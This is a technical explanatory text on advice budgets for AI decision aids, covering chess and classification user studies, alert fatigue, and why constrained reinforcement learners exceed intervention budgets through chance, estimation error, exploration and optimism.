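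The first simulation tested which move to choose, leaving aside when to intervene. The researchers took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings (800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400). In each position they compared the player's own move, Stockfish's move and the move with the highest Q_H, which they call Valuemax. They then had the network play out the rest of the game 64 times. Valuemax had the highest win rate at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points at 800 but only about 0.3 points at 2400, where players are better able to follow up a strong move.

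The second simulation covered whole games and used the threshold rule, with 2,560 games for each combination of strategy, threshold and rating. Valuemax did better than Stockfish at budgets up to 0.5 for players rated 800, but only up to 0.05 for those rated 2400. Stockfish was better at large budgets for every rating. The theory predicts this because when advice overrides most of a player's moves, the resulting play is much more like an engine's, and Stockfish's assumption of perfect play becomes more accurate than Valuemax's assumption of human play.

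These simulations are biased towards Valuemax because the same network chose its moves and simulated the human player. If the network modelled human play wrongly, the error would affect both, and the simulations could not reveal it. The researchers therefore ran a trial with 20 players from local chess clubs, who played 30 games each, 600 in total. Each game began from a position in which the researchers had made one move, chosen by Valuemax, by Stockfish or to represent ordinary human play. The participant then played against the network, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

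Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after a Valuemax move than after either alternative. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600, the gap exceeded 35 percentage points. For players rated 2000 to 2400, Valuemax and Stockfish did not differ.

The large gaps don't show how much a typical player would gain, because the researchers used only positions where the network predicted that Valuemax would beat both alternatives by at least 20 points. They explain that in ordinary positions the expected differences are so small that a trial could need tens of thousands of games. This selection also tends to favor positions where the network has overestimated the advantage, which may help explain why the predicted 20 points disappeared among the strongest players. The researchers mention another possible reason, which is that strong players are harder to model.

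The participants also had no chance to refuse the move, so the trial did not measure adherence. It also did not test whether an assistant can find the right moments to intervene during a real game, because every game started at the intervention. The trial does support the claim that advice should suit the person who has to follow it up, at least for weaker players.

### When help makes people less accurate

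In chess, more overrides by a strong engine generally mean more wins, but advice that people can misread or wrongly reject may do harm. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies when to show such advice. It considers classification decisions that don't affect one another, such as whether an email is fraudulent. It defines the *value of information* as the probability that a person gets a case wrong without help minus the probability that they do so with help. A negative value means that help makes an error more likely.

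They prove that the best policy under a budget B, here a share of cases, is a threshold rule. It ranks cases by the value of help and helps with the top share B, but never where the value is below zero. With twenty emails and a budget of 30 percent, it would help with the six where help is most valuable, or with four if help has a positive value for only four. The proof assumes that the values vary continuously, which rules out ties at the threshold, so the policy never needs to randomise as it did in the ten-decision problem.

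Nobody can judge the same email for the first time both with and without help, so the researchers used data in which different people judged each email under the two conditions. From this they estimated the value of help for an average person. They calculated each error rate separately for fraudulent and legitimate emails, since people may miss fraudulent emails more often than they wrongly flag legitimate ones, and help may affect the two errors differently.

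A policy based on estimates can be worse than giving no help at all, but the paper limits how much worse. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated values, B̂ the share of cases that actually get help, and λ̂ the threshold. Then:

error rate with the policy − error rate with no help ≤ √B̂ × e − λ̂ × B̂

The last term is there because every case that gets help has an estimated value of at least λ̂. The first term is the maximum amount by which the estimates for those cases can overstate the benefit. If e is 0.1, a quarter of cases get help and the threshold λ̂ is 0.08, the policy can raise the error rate by at most 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

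The researchers first tested the policy on recorded answers. For emails, the help was a machine-learning model's verdict. People were right about 79 percent of the time without it and 76 percent when they always saw it. The selective policy reached about 81 percent at a budget of 30 percent. A simpler policy gave help where the model was least certain of the answer, but help isn't always useful in hard cases, and this policy never did better than no help.

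In the second task, people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, aided by a short list of likely categories. Accuracy was about 77 percent without help and 85 percent with constant help. The selective policy peaked at about 86 percent, with a budget of 90 percent. The best budget therefore differed greatly between the two tasks, even with the same method.

### Help people request and help a machine chooses

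Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies, one for each task, with 545 people in all. Each participant classified 20 items and could get help on at most 6 or at most 14 of them. The learned policy chose which items came with help in one condition, and participants requested help themselves in the other.

| Task and cap | Who chose | Average number of items with help | Accuracy | Adherence |
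|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 6 | Policy | 5 | 81% | 81% |
| Emails, 6 | Participant | 3.9 | 82% | 96% |
| Emails, 14 | Policy | 9 | 84% | 89% |
| Emails, 14 | Participant | 6.4 | 84% | 95% |
| Images, 6 | Policy | 6 | 75% | 91% |
| Images, 6 | Participant | 3.7 | 73% | 92% |
| Images, 14 | Policy | 14 | 84% | 92% |
| Images, 14 | Participant | 6.0 | 81% | 94% |

Adherence here is the share of answers that agreed with the help, among items for which the policy would have provided it. For images, choosing any category on the suggested list counted as agreement. Averaged over the two caps, the policy improved accuracy on images from 77 to 80 percent, a statistically significant difference. On emails, accuracy was 82 percent with the policy and 83 percent with requested help, which is no real difference.

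How often people followed the help may explain the difference between the tasks. On emails, people agreed with 96 percent of the help they had requested but only 85 percent of the help the policy gave them. On images, the figures were 93 and 91 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that if participants had always adopted the model's answer when the policy showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85 percent instead of 82. That result would change in a task where the model was wrong more often, since the help in the email study was incorrect in only 75 of 1,227 cases.

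Participants who could request help on up to 14 images requested it on only about 6, while the policy provided it on 14, so the policy's advantage on images could come partly from giving more help. One reason participants made few requests is that the five most accurate won a bonus, and ties went to whoever had asked for less help.

People and the policy also chose differently. With the lower cap, the policy would have chosen 40 percent of the images on which people requested help. Random requests would have matched it 30 percent of the time, because it chose 30 percent of all images. For emails with the same cap, the overlap was 31 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance. We can't tell from these low overlaps who chose better, because no group in the studies received help at random.

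An earlier experiment did include that comparison. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Participants gave their own estimate first, and a learned policy showed them an algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. The policy had no fixed budget and gave advice on 37 percent of cases.

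Noti and Chen scored the final estimates as 1 minus the squared error. The average score was 0.719 with no advice, 0.755 with advice at random moments, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.781 with the learned policy. Random advice appeared about as often as the learned policy was expected to give advice, but it scored lower than constant advice. The learned policy's improvement therefore depended on choosing the right cases, not just on giving less advice. A policy with advance information about when the algorithm would be more accurate scored 0.825, so better timing could still raise scores considerably.

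### Advice that affects later attention

All these methods assume that the value of advice doesn't depend on how much the user has already received. Steyvers and Mayer argue that too much advice makes users pay less attention later. In their simulations, redundant advice lowers the user's engagement, which recovers when advice corrects a mistake or when the user ignores advice and gets the decision wrong. The adviser cannot observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from the user's results and plans several decisions ahead.

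With the standard settings, the best policy advised on half of all decisions. It also advised on half when simulated users got 10 percent of the familiar decisions wrong, but it advised on every decision when they got 20 percent wrong. The right amount of advice can therefore change abruptly with a small change in the user's skill.

The model assumes that users can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, but they often can't when the outcome is delayed or never known.

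Experiments with people give partial support. In Noti and Chen's random-advice group, chance determined how often each person got advice, and those who got it less often were more likely to follow it (the correlation between advice frequency and acceptance rate was −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect" but did not establish its cause. Giacchetta and colleagues' email study found no such pattern. Adherence to the policy's help was 81 percent with the lower cap and 89 percent with the higher one, although the difference between caps was not statistically significant overall.

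The effect may depend on the person. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser, and analysed results from 455 of them. The adviser gave one group no advice on two randomly chosen decisions, while the other group always got advice. Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

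Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly, 53 percent accepted the advice after the adviser had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38 percent after constant advice. Among everyone else, 68 percent accepted it after some silence and 73 percent after constant advice. This 5-point drop could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

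A further exploratory analysis, based on 182 answers, suggests that withholding some advice prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent with constant advice and went from 61 to 67 percent with some silence. The fall under constant advice was not quite statistically significant by itself.

The researchers attribute the effect to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the adviser sometimes stayed silent, but in the paper's statistical model this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the adviser told the other group to switch to a different option even if their first choice was equally good. The researchers found no sign that this disagreement caused the decline, but the experiment still compares silence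 with advice that was often of little use. Good advice might not tire people in the same way.

Clinical data suggest that the number of alerts at one time may matter more than the total over months. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30 percent lower likelihood of acceptance. Repeated reminders were also associated with lower acceptance, and more than a quarter of reminders repeated one the same clinician had received about the same patient within a year. However, the response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, unlike the gradual decline among the Los Angeles physicians. Both studies are observational, so they don't establish how long the effect of too many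 alerts lasts.

### How to set D

In theory, D should increase until the next intervention is worth less than the interruption it causes. In the ten-junction example, the first intervention saves 8.6 minutes on average, the second another 7.7, the third another 6.9, and the tenth only 1.4. For a driver who would rather lose two minutes than be interrupted again, D should be nine.

The numbers will be less tidy in practice, but the same calculation can use estimates of Δ or of the value of information. It may show that advice is useful in fewer cases than expected. Giacchetta and colleagues' policy estimated that advice would have positive value for only about 53 percent of emails, so raising the budget from 60 to 90 percent would have made no difference. The adviser should be free to use less than D, because having to use all of it would lead it to give harmful advice.

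The calculation also depends on how people respond to advice at that frequency. Adherence estimates from a trial with constant advice may be too low for self-rated experts who would get advice only occasionally, and too high for novices. Wolczynski and colleagues' results are a reason to try different values of D for these two groups, although their experiment tested only one pattern of silence and lasted about 15 minutes.

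A budget also needs a suitable period. Ancker and colleagues' findings favour a limit for each patient visit, since a daily limit would still allow many reminders to arrive at once. The evidence for any particular limit is weak. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not show that the number of alerts was the cause.

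A designer could instead find D by experiment. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, used this approach for a different kind of control. In their wildfire-fighting game, the AI removes the options it considers worst, and the player chooses from the rest. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how many options remain. The researchers prove that the player's expected result changes smoothly with this setting, so results at one value give information about nearby values. Their search method divides the range into intervals, tests the midpoint of each with players, drops the clearly worse intervals and halves the others.

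In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. With this support, they did about 30 percent better than people playing on their own and more than 2 percent better than the AI alone. The proof doesn't cover advice budgets. But if adherence is fixed, the best result achievable under an expected budget also changes predictably with D, because each additional unit of D adds no more than the one before. Testing a few well-spaced values of D would then be enough to find roughly where the benefit levels off. If adherence changes with D, the best value could lie between two that both look poor.

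Finally, the budget a designer sets may differ from the amount of advice people get. Giacchetta and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of cases and applied them to another. For emails, budgets of 30 and 70 percent led to help on 24 and 46 percent of cases. The larger shortfall arose mainly because the policy withheld help that was estimated to be harmful or useless. For images, the same budgets led to help on 33 and 71 percent of cases, slightly over the limit both times. They set the image threshold using about 120 cases and applied it to 241 others. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically move the share of cases with help about five percentage points above or below a 30 percent target, even though the policy had finished learning.

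## Why a learning system spends more advice than it is allowed

An assistant that is still learning about a driver and a road network can exceed its advice budget by much more than the finished image policy did. How large the excess appears also depends on how researchers measure it.

### How to measure overspending

Let N(π) be the expected number of interventions in one episode under policy π, and let D be the budget. The *violation in expectation* is N(π) − D. The *realised violation* is the actual number of interventions in a particular episode minus D. With a budget of two, a policy with N(π) = 2 has no violation in expectation, but an episode with four interventions has a realised violation of two.

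Chen and colleagues report an *advice count gap*, which is the budget minus the expected count, D − N(π). A negative gap means overspending. They calculate the gap during training, while the system is still updating its policy, and again when evaluating the learned policy. Their results are averages over five runs, so overspending by one in one run and underspending by one in another would cancel out.

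Training involves many episodes and a changing policy, so researchers add up the violations. If π₁ to π_K are the policies used in K episodes, there are two common totals:

- The *signed total* is the sum of N(π_k) − D over all the episodes.
- The *positive-part total* is the sum of max(0, N(π_k) − D), which ignores every episode whose policy stays within the budget.

For example, suppose the budget is two and a system alternates between a policy that averages three interventions and a policy that averages one.

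| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Signed violation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Positive part | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Realised count | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Realised excess | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The signed total is zero, although half the episodes used a policy that breaks the budget. The last row shows the excess advice the driver heard. Episode 4 exceeded the limit even though its policy averages only one intervention, and episode 1 stayed within the limit by luck.

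### How underspending hides overspending

Efroni and colleagues call this offsetting "error cancellations". A low positive-part total guarantees a low signed total, but the reverse is not true. This matters when comparing learning methods, because their guarantees use different totals. Efroni and colleagues proved limits on the positive-part total for two methods that solve a linear program before each episode. For two methods that need less computation and adjust a penalty on advice instead, they could prove limits only on the signed total.

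Their limit on the positive-part total grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from smaller terms. In long training runs, quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the limit on the average violation per episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a limit also restricts how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the positive-part total after 10,000 episodes is 100, at most 200 of them can have used a policy that exceeds the budget by half an intervention or more. A signed total of 100 would allow such policies in thousands of episodes.

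Which of two methods does better can depend on which total is used. Müller and colleagues simulated small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which the reward conflicted with the constraint. A standard penalty-adjusting method had the better signed total, while a version modified to damp its oscillations had the better positive-part total. The standard method's policies kept moving back and forth across the limit throughout the simulation.

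Exceeding the budget also raises the reward. In the ten-decision problem, a policy that advises on every hard decision gains 1.5 per episode, while the best policy within the budget gains 1.0. A designer who looked only at the reward would prefer the policy that exceeds the budget. In Müller and colleagues' simulations, the standard method's average reward could also exceed the best reward available within the limit.

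A good average over training is also weak evidence that the policy people eventually use will stay within budget. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, stress that deployment relies on a single policy, usually the last one. If training alternates between policies that average three and one pieces of advice per trip, the last policy could be either, depending on when training stops. The designer could instead keep all the policies and pick one at random before each trip. That would meet the expected budget of two, but the driver would get an overspending policy on half of all trips.

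### Five causes

The causes of overspending differ in when they act and in whether more data reduces them.

| Cause | Training | Evaluation | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimation error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploration | Yes | Only if the system keeps experimenting | Yes, because less is left to learn |
| Optimism | Yes | Only if the designer deploys an optimistic plan | Yes |
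| Change in the person or task | If it happens during training | Yes | Only new data, and only if the system uses it to update |

Chance affects the realised count of every policy, including a perfect one. The other causes can push the expected count itself above D.

### Chance

The optimal policy in the ten-decision problem advises on two-thirds of hard decisions, and 30 percent of decisions are hard. Each decision therefore gets advice with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so the number of interventions follows a binomial distribution:

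| Interventions in the episode | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.7% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

The average number of interventions per episode is exactly two, but about 32 percent of episodes have more than two. Over 1,000 episodes, the driver would receive roughly 480 pieces of advice above the limit of two per episode. The positive-part total would still be zero, because it uses the expected count.

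Aiming a little below the budget doesn't help much. The best policy that uses neither randomness nor memory averages 1.8 interventions per episode, but it still exceeds the budget of two in about 26 percent of episodes.

Policies with the same average can also differ in how often they exceed the limit. The version that draws lots before each episode, and then advises on every hard decision or none, also averages two but exceeds two in 41 percent of episodes. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, found similar differences in settings including clinical treatment, equipment maintenance and a digital-health trial in which the cost is the number of notifications sent. In one set of strategies whose average costs were all within the budget, several had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above it.

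An ordinary planner has trouble detecting this because it adds up costs step by step. That works for an average but not for the probability of exceeding a limit, as Kim and Jang prove. Suppose each of two junctions gets advice on half of all trips, and the cap is one intervention per trip. The average is one intervention per trip, regardless of how advice at one junction relates to advice at the other. If the two are independent, a quarter of trips exceed the cap. If both junctions always get advice on the same trips, half of trips exceed it, and if they never get it on the same trip, none do.

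Correlation between decisions also affects how large the excess is. Suppose that bad weather makes all ten decisions hard on 30 percent of trips, and that all ten are easy on the rest. Advising on two-thirds of hard decisions still averages two interventions per trip, and about 30 percent of trips exceed two, much as before. But the driver hears an average of 6.7 pieces of advice on the bad-weather trips, so the average excess over all trips rises from 0.48 to 1.4.

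In longer episodes, overspending becomes more common but smaller relative to the budget. With 100 independent decisions and a budget of 20, a system with the same advice rate exceeds the budget in 44 percent of episodes. The standard deviation of the number of times it advises is a fifth of the budget, compared with more than three-fifths for ten decisions and a budget of two.

Kim and Jang note that this kind of risk remains even when the planner has an exact model of how the system behaves. Removing it requires changing the policy, for example by adding a counter that stops advice when the budget runs out.

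### Estimation error

Now suppose that 40 percent of decisions are hard but the system estimates 30 percent. It still advises on two-thirds of the hard ones, so the average is 10 × 0.4 × 2/3 = 2.67 interventions per episode, which is 0.67 over the limit. About 52 percent of episodes have more than two. Testing the policy inside the system's own model would miss the problem, because the average there is exactly two.

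The same calculation works for any task and policy. Chen and colleagues treat the number of interventions as a reward, so they can compare its expected total under the estimated and true transition probabilities.

Let p be the true transition probabilities from the adviser's side and p̂ the estimated ones. Let Ĉ_h(s) be the number of interventions the system expects from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. A standard identity gives the error in the expected count:

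true count − estimated count = the sum over steps h of the average of Σ_s′ [p(s′ | s, m) − p̂(s′ | s, m)] × Ĉ_{h+1}(s′)

The average is over the states s and choices m that the policy actually encounters at step h. Each term multiplies the error in the probability of reaching a state by the amount of advice the system expects to give from there. An error therefore doesn't affect the count if it only shifts probability between states with the same expected amount of later advice.

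In the ten-decision problem, reaching a hard decision instead of an easy one adds two-thirds of an intervention on average. The system underestimates the probability of a hard decision by 0.1 at each of the ten decisions, including the first. These errors add up to 10 × 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.67 interventions, the same as before.

The identity also limits how wrong the expected count can be. If the starting state is known and the absolute errors in the transition probabilities add up to no more than δ at every step, the expected count can be wrong by at most δ × H(H − 1)/4 over H steps. For δ = 0.02, that is 0.45 interventions over ten steps and 1.9 over twenty. The limit is about four times as large for twenty steps because errors can occur at twice as many steps and each can affect up to twice as much later advice.

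A system can also exceed its budget when it misjudges how often people follow its advice. Suppose an assistant always recommends staying off the motorway at the first junction, and gives three more recommendations if the driver ignores it. If the system assumes an adherence level of 0.8, it expects to give 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 recommendations, which is within a budget of two. If the true adherence level is 0.5, the expected number is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which is over the budget.

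Estimates can be wrong in the other direction too. If only 20 percent of decisions are hard and the system estimates that 30 percent are, it will average 1.33 interventions and leave part of the budget unused. The two kinds of error don't balance out over many systems, because planning favours errors that make advice appear to use less of the budget than it does.

For example, a planner with a budget of two interventions might compare ten plans that each average 2.5. Its estimate of each average is equally likely to be 0.6 too high or 0.6 too low, independently of the others. Each plan therefore has an even chance of appearing to average 1.9, and the chance that at least one seems to fit the budget is 99.9 percent. If these plans earn more than any plan that really fits, the planner will choose one of them. A planner that compares thousands of policies has many more chances to make this mistake,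 although the errors in its estimates will usually be related.

### Exploration

An assistant can learn how a driver usually behaves without giving advice, but it has to give advice to learn how the driver responds to it. Chen and colleagues estimate the adherence level for a recommendation in a given state from the times the assistant made that recommendation in that state.

Estimating adherence can take a lot of advice. If the true adherence level is 0.6, an estimate from 25 recommendations has a standard error of about 0.10, and halving that error requires 100 recommendations. An assistant that gives each recommendation at most once per trip would need at least 100 trips to reach that precision for one recommendation. Most assistants have many states and several possible recommendations in each.

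A system can collect data faster by ignoring the budget during training. Chen and colleagues' main method begins with an exploration phase in which the system chooses the recommendation whose consequences are most uncertain and cannot defer. In a ten-step task, every exploration episode therefore contains ten recommendations, eight more than a budget of two allows. The system applies the budget only afterwards, when it plans.

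Müller and colleagues argue that no method can explore an unknown constrained problem without violations unless it has some additional information, because a system can't identify an unsafe action before trying it. This is less of an obstacle for an advice budget, since each recommendation is known in advance to use one unit and the system can keep count. An assistant limited to two recommendations per trip could try two on every trip without exceeding the limit.

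The disadvantage is that learning is slower, because collecting the same number of responses takes five times as many trips at two recommendations per trip as at ten. Other methods assume that the system starts with a safe policy it can fall back on. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a policy satisfies the limit but usually doesn't explore enough to learn the whole task. At the extreme, a system that never gives advice always stays within its budget, but it could run for years without learning anything about adherence.

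Exploration normally stops when training ends. If the designer wants the finished assistant to keep testing new advice, the budget must also cover those tests.

### Optimism

Many learning systems use optimism to decide what to explore. They keep a range of models consistent with the data and plan as if the most favourable one were true. The plan works well if that model is right, and otherwise following the plan produces data that helps to rule the model out.

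*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) applies this approach to tasks with a budget. The algorithm sets a plausible range for each transition probability, then chooses a policy and a set of probabilities together. The policy has to meet the budget only under the chosen probabilities. The algorithm favors probabilities under which the person rarely needs help, because the person then does well and a policy that advises generously appears to stay within the budget.

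In the ten-decision problem, suppose the data are consistent with anything from 20 to 40 percent of decisions being hard, and the person earns more on easy decisions than on hard ones. The most favourable model then has 20 percent hard decisions, an average of two per episode. Under that model the budget covers every hard decision, so the system advises on all of them. If the true share is 30 percent, the system gives three pieces of advice per episode on average and exceeds two in 62 percent of episodes. A system that assumed 30 percent, the middle of the range, would have met the expected budget exactly.

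Ordinary estimation error can lead to too much advice or too little, but optimistic estimates make too much more likely because they are designed to make the limit easier to satisfy. Efroni and colleagues use them because they require that the true best policy always remain among those the system is allowed to choose. If a few unlucky observations led the system to set the limit too strictly, it might exclude that policy and never correct the error.

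They do the same for costs the system has to learn, using the lowest plausible value for each one. This would work poorly for an advice budget, because a general-purpose program that gave each recommendation a cost of 0.7 while it had little data would plan for up to 2.9 interventions under a budget of two. In a faster variant, they combine uncertainty about costs and transitions into one discount and multiply the transition part by the length of the episode. This discount can make the estimated cost of advice negative in an unfamiliar state. A designer can avoid the error from learned costs by fixing the cost of each intervention at one. Kalagarla and colleagues assume known costs, so their system is optimistic only about transitions.

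Bura and colleagues tested the optimistic linear-programming method in a simulation that closely resembles an advice budget. A wireless station sends video to a device over ten steps and chooses between a fast and a slow service at each step. The fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and the slow one with probability 0.1. The aim is to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service no more than five times on average. Each use of the fast service uses one unit of the budget, just as each intervention does.

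Over 20 runs, the optimistic method violated the limit significantly during learning, while two methods that planned with deliberately high cost estimates did not. Bura and colleagues measured how far each episode's expected cost exceeded the limit and counted episodes under the limit as zero, so neither chance nor cancellation between episodes can explain the difference. However, the optimistic method also had to learn the costs in this test, so the result doesn't show how much of the violation came from optimism about transitions alone.

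The learner's estimates become less optimistic as the plausible ranges narrow, and the extra advice helps narrow them. Kalagarla and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, a limit on the number of episodes that use a policy outside a chosen tolerance ε. With a budget of two and ε = 0.5, a policy that averages 2.5 interventions counts as acceptable. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the unacceptable episodes occur, so a designer can't assume they will all come at the start.

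### A person or task that changes

The simulated players that Chen and colleagues used never changed, so the experiments can't show how much overspending a change would cause.

A change in conditions after training has the same effect as a wrong estimate. Suppose an assistant correctly learns during the summer that 30 percent of decisions are hard, and winter weather then raises the share to 40 percent. If the policy stays the same, the average rises from 2 to 2.67 interventions per trip, and the share of trips with more than two rises from 32 to 52 percent. More summer data would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the summer share more precise.

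New data helps only if the system gives it enough weight. After 1,000 summer trips and 100 winter trips, a system that pooled all its data would estimate that 31 percent of decisions are hard, and it would still average about 2.6 interventions per winter trip. If it used only the winter trips, its estimate would be close to 40 percent and the average would return to about two. But discarding old data too quickly makes the estimate unreliable, and one based on just five winter trips could easily be wrong by seven percentage points.

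The advice itself might also cause the change. If the driver in the motorway example became tired of advice and adherence fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected count would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. The extra advice might then reduce adherence further. This spiral is speculative, but it is worth checking for because responses declined among the Los Angeles physicians. Other changes would reduce the amount of advice. For example, a driver who learns the route may stop making the wrong turns that lead to more advice.

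### How far more data helps

In the original ten-decision problem, ten trips give the assistant 100 decisions to learn from, so its estimate of the share of hard decisions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the assistant advises on 79 percent of hard decisions instead of two-thirds. It then averages 2.36 interventions per trip, and 43 percent of trips have more than two interventions.

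After 1,000 trips, an estimate that is one standard error too low leads to an average of 2.03 pieces of advice per trip, and 33 percent of trips exceed two. Perfect knowledge would reduce that only to 32 percent. Almost all the overspending is now due to chance, and more data would make no noticeable difference to the driver.

A designer can check which kind of overspending remains by running the finished policy without updates and comparing its average count with D. Ten trips are too few for a reliable check, because a policy with a true average of two will average 2.7 or more about 6 percent of the time, and a policy with a true average of 2.67 will do so only about half the time. Over 100 trips, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.13, which is small enough to tell the two policies apart easily. If the average is two and the driver still objects to the trips with three or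 four interventions, the designer needs a hard cap.

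## Exploring first and planning for any budget afterwards

Estimation error shrinks as a system collects data, so collecting plenty of data before planning any advice policy is one way to limit how far the policy exceeds its budget. *Reward-free exploration*, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), works this way. The system first explores to learn how the task works, ignoring rewards, and then uses the resulting model to plan for whatever goal the designer sets.

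Exploring first suits an advice budget because, in the standard model, the roads, the driver's habits and the driver's adherence do not depend on the budget D. If the driver decides to allow four interventions per trip instead of two, only one number in the linear program changes. Chen and colleagues use this approach in RFE-CMDP, a method for systems that start with no knowledge of the task or the person.

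Suppose an assistant in the ten-decision problem explores for 100 trips and estimates that 28.5 percent of decisions are hard, when the true share is 30 percent. An error of that size is typical after 1,000 decisions. The assistant can then plan for several budgets from the same estimate:

| Budget D | Planned advice | True average per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% of hard decisions | 1.05 |
| 2 | 70% of hard decisions | 2.11 |
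| 4 | All hard decisions and 16% of easy ones | 4.13 |

Every plan runs slightly over its budget because of the same small error, and none requires another exploration trip. But RFE-CMDP advises at every decision while it explores, so it makes 1,000 recommendations over the 100 trips, compared with the 200 that a budget of two per trip would have allowed.

### How the system decides what to explore

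At each step, the system records the state, its recommendation, what the person did, the reward and the next state. From these records it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the adviser's side. It also gives each recommendation m, in each state s and at each step h, an uncertainty score W:

W_h(s, m) = 16H² × φ/n + (1 + 1/H) × Σ_s′ p̂(s′ | s, m) × (highest W at s′ in step h + 1)

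The score can't exceed H, and it is zero after the last step. Here n is the number of times the system has made that recommendation in that state at that step, and p̂ is the estimated transition probability. The factor φ is a safety margin that grows slowly with n:

φ = 6 log(4HSA/(εδ)) + S log(8e(n + 1))

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε is the error the designer will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

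The first term of W measures how little data the system has on the recommendation itself. If it has recommended a left turn at some junction 100 times and a right turn 25 times, this term is more than three times as large for the right turn. The second term measures how little data it has on what comes afterwards. A familiar junction can still have a high score if one of its exits leads to a road the driver has rarely taken. At each step the system makes the recommendation with the highest score, so it steers the driver towards unfamiliar parts of the network.

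Exploration is therefore ordinary backward planning with uncertainty in place of reward. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Sobhan Miryoosefi and Chi Jin, applies the same principle to tasks in which numerical features describe each state and action. Its explorer receives a reward equal to its uncertainty divided by H. Because states share features, experience at one junction also reduces uncertainty about similar junctions, whereas RFE-CMDP learns about every state separately.

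Exploration stops when the highest score at the starting state, W₁, is small enough:

W₁ + 4e√W₁ ≤ ε/H

The left side limits how far the model's predictions can be from the truth, whichever policy the designer later chooses. The square root appears because W behaves like a squared error. Halving the prediction error means cutting W to about a quarter, which takes roughly four times as much data.

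Chen and colleagues divide the tolerance by H because they want the model to work for every penalty per recommendation from zero up to H. A higher penalty is never needed, since the total reward in an episode can't exceed H. When the penalty is close to H, a single recommendation can change the score by almost H, and prediction errors grow in proportion. Dividing the tolerance by H compensates for this but requires about H² times as many episodes. The number of episodes grows as H³SA/ε² for a version that only maximises reward, with no penalty or budget. Chen and colleagues give a rate of H⁵SA/ε² for the version that covers all penalties.

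### Exploration without a budget

An explorer that can't defer uses a lot of advice and never directly observes what the person does without it. The reward-only variant in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper has the same limitation. This matters because a finished policy with a budget of two in ten steps defers at the other eight, so its results depend mostly on what the person does without advice. The explorer can sometimes work this out from rejected advice. For example, the driver who normally turns left, goes straight or turns right in the ratio 5:3:2 chooses between left and straight in the ratio 5:3 after rejecting "turn right", and between straight and right in the ratio 3:2 after rejecting "turn left". Together, these two ratios give the driver's usual habits.

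The calculation relies on the model's assumption about how people behave after rejecting advice, and it needs at least three actions. With only two, rejecting one always means taking the other, so a rejection gives no information about how often the driver would have chosen that action anyway. The calculation is also slow when people follow most of the advice. In Chen and colleagues' *Flappy Bird* simulations, players followed 90 percent of recommendations (70 percent for the move that takes the bird up two cells), so only about one recommendation in ten showed what the player would otherwise have done.

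A designer could fix this by adding the defer action to the explorer's choices, or by recording how the person performs alone before exploration begins, which uses no advice. Neither change would keep the explorer within the budget, because W has no term that penalizes advice.

Later work, such as *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), combines reward-free learning with constraints on the exploration itself.

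If the designer already has a road map and records of how the driver behaves alone, the system only has to learn the adherence levels. Chen and colleagues have a separate algorithm for this case. It starts by assuming that the person follows all advice and lowers its estimates as refusals accumulate, always planning with the highest plausible adherence. The number of episodes in which its policy falls more than ε short of the best reward grows as H²S²A/ε². But this algorithm has no budget. If one were added, the algorithm could exceed it wherever ignored advice leads to more advice, as in the motorway example.

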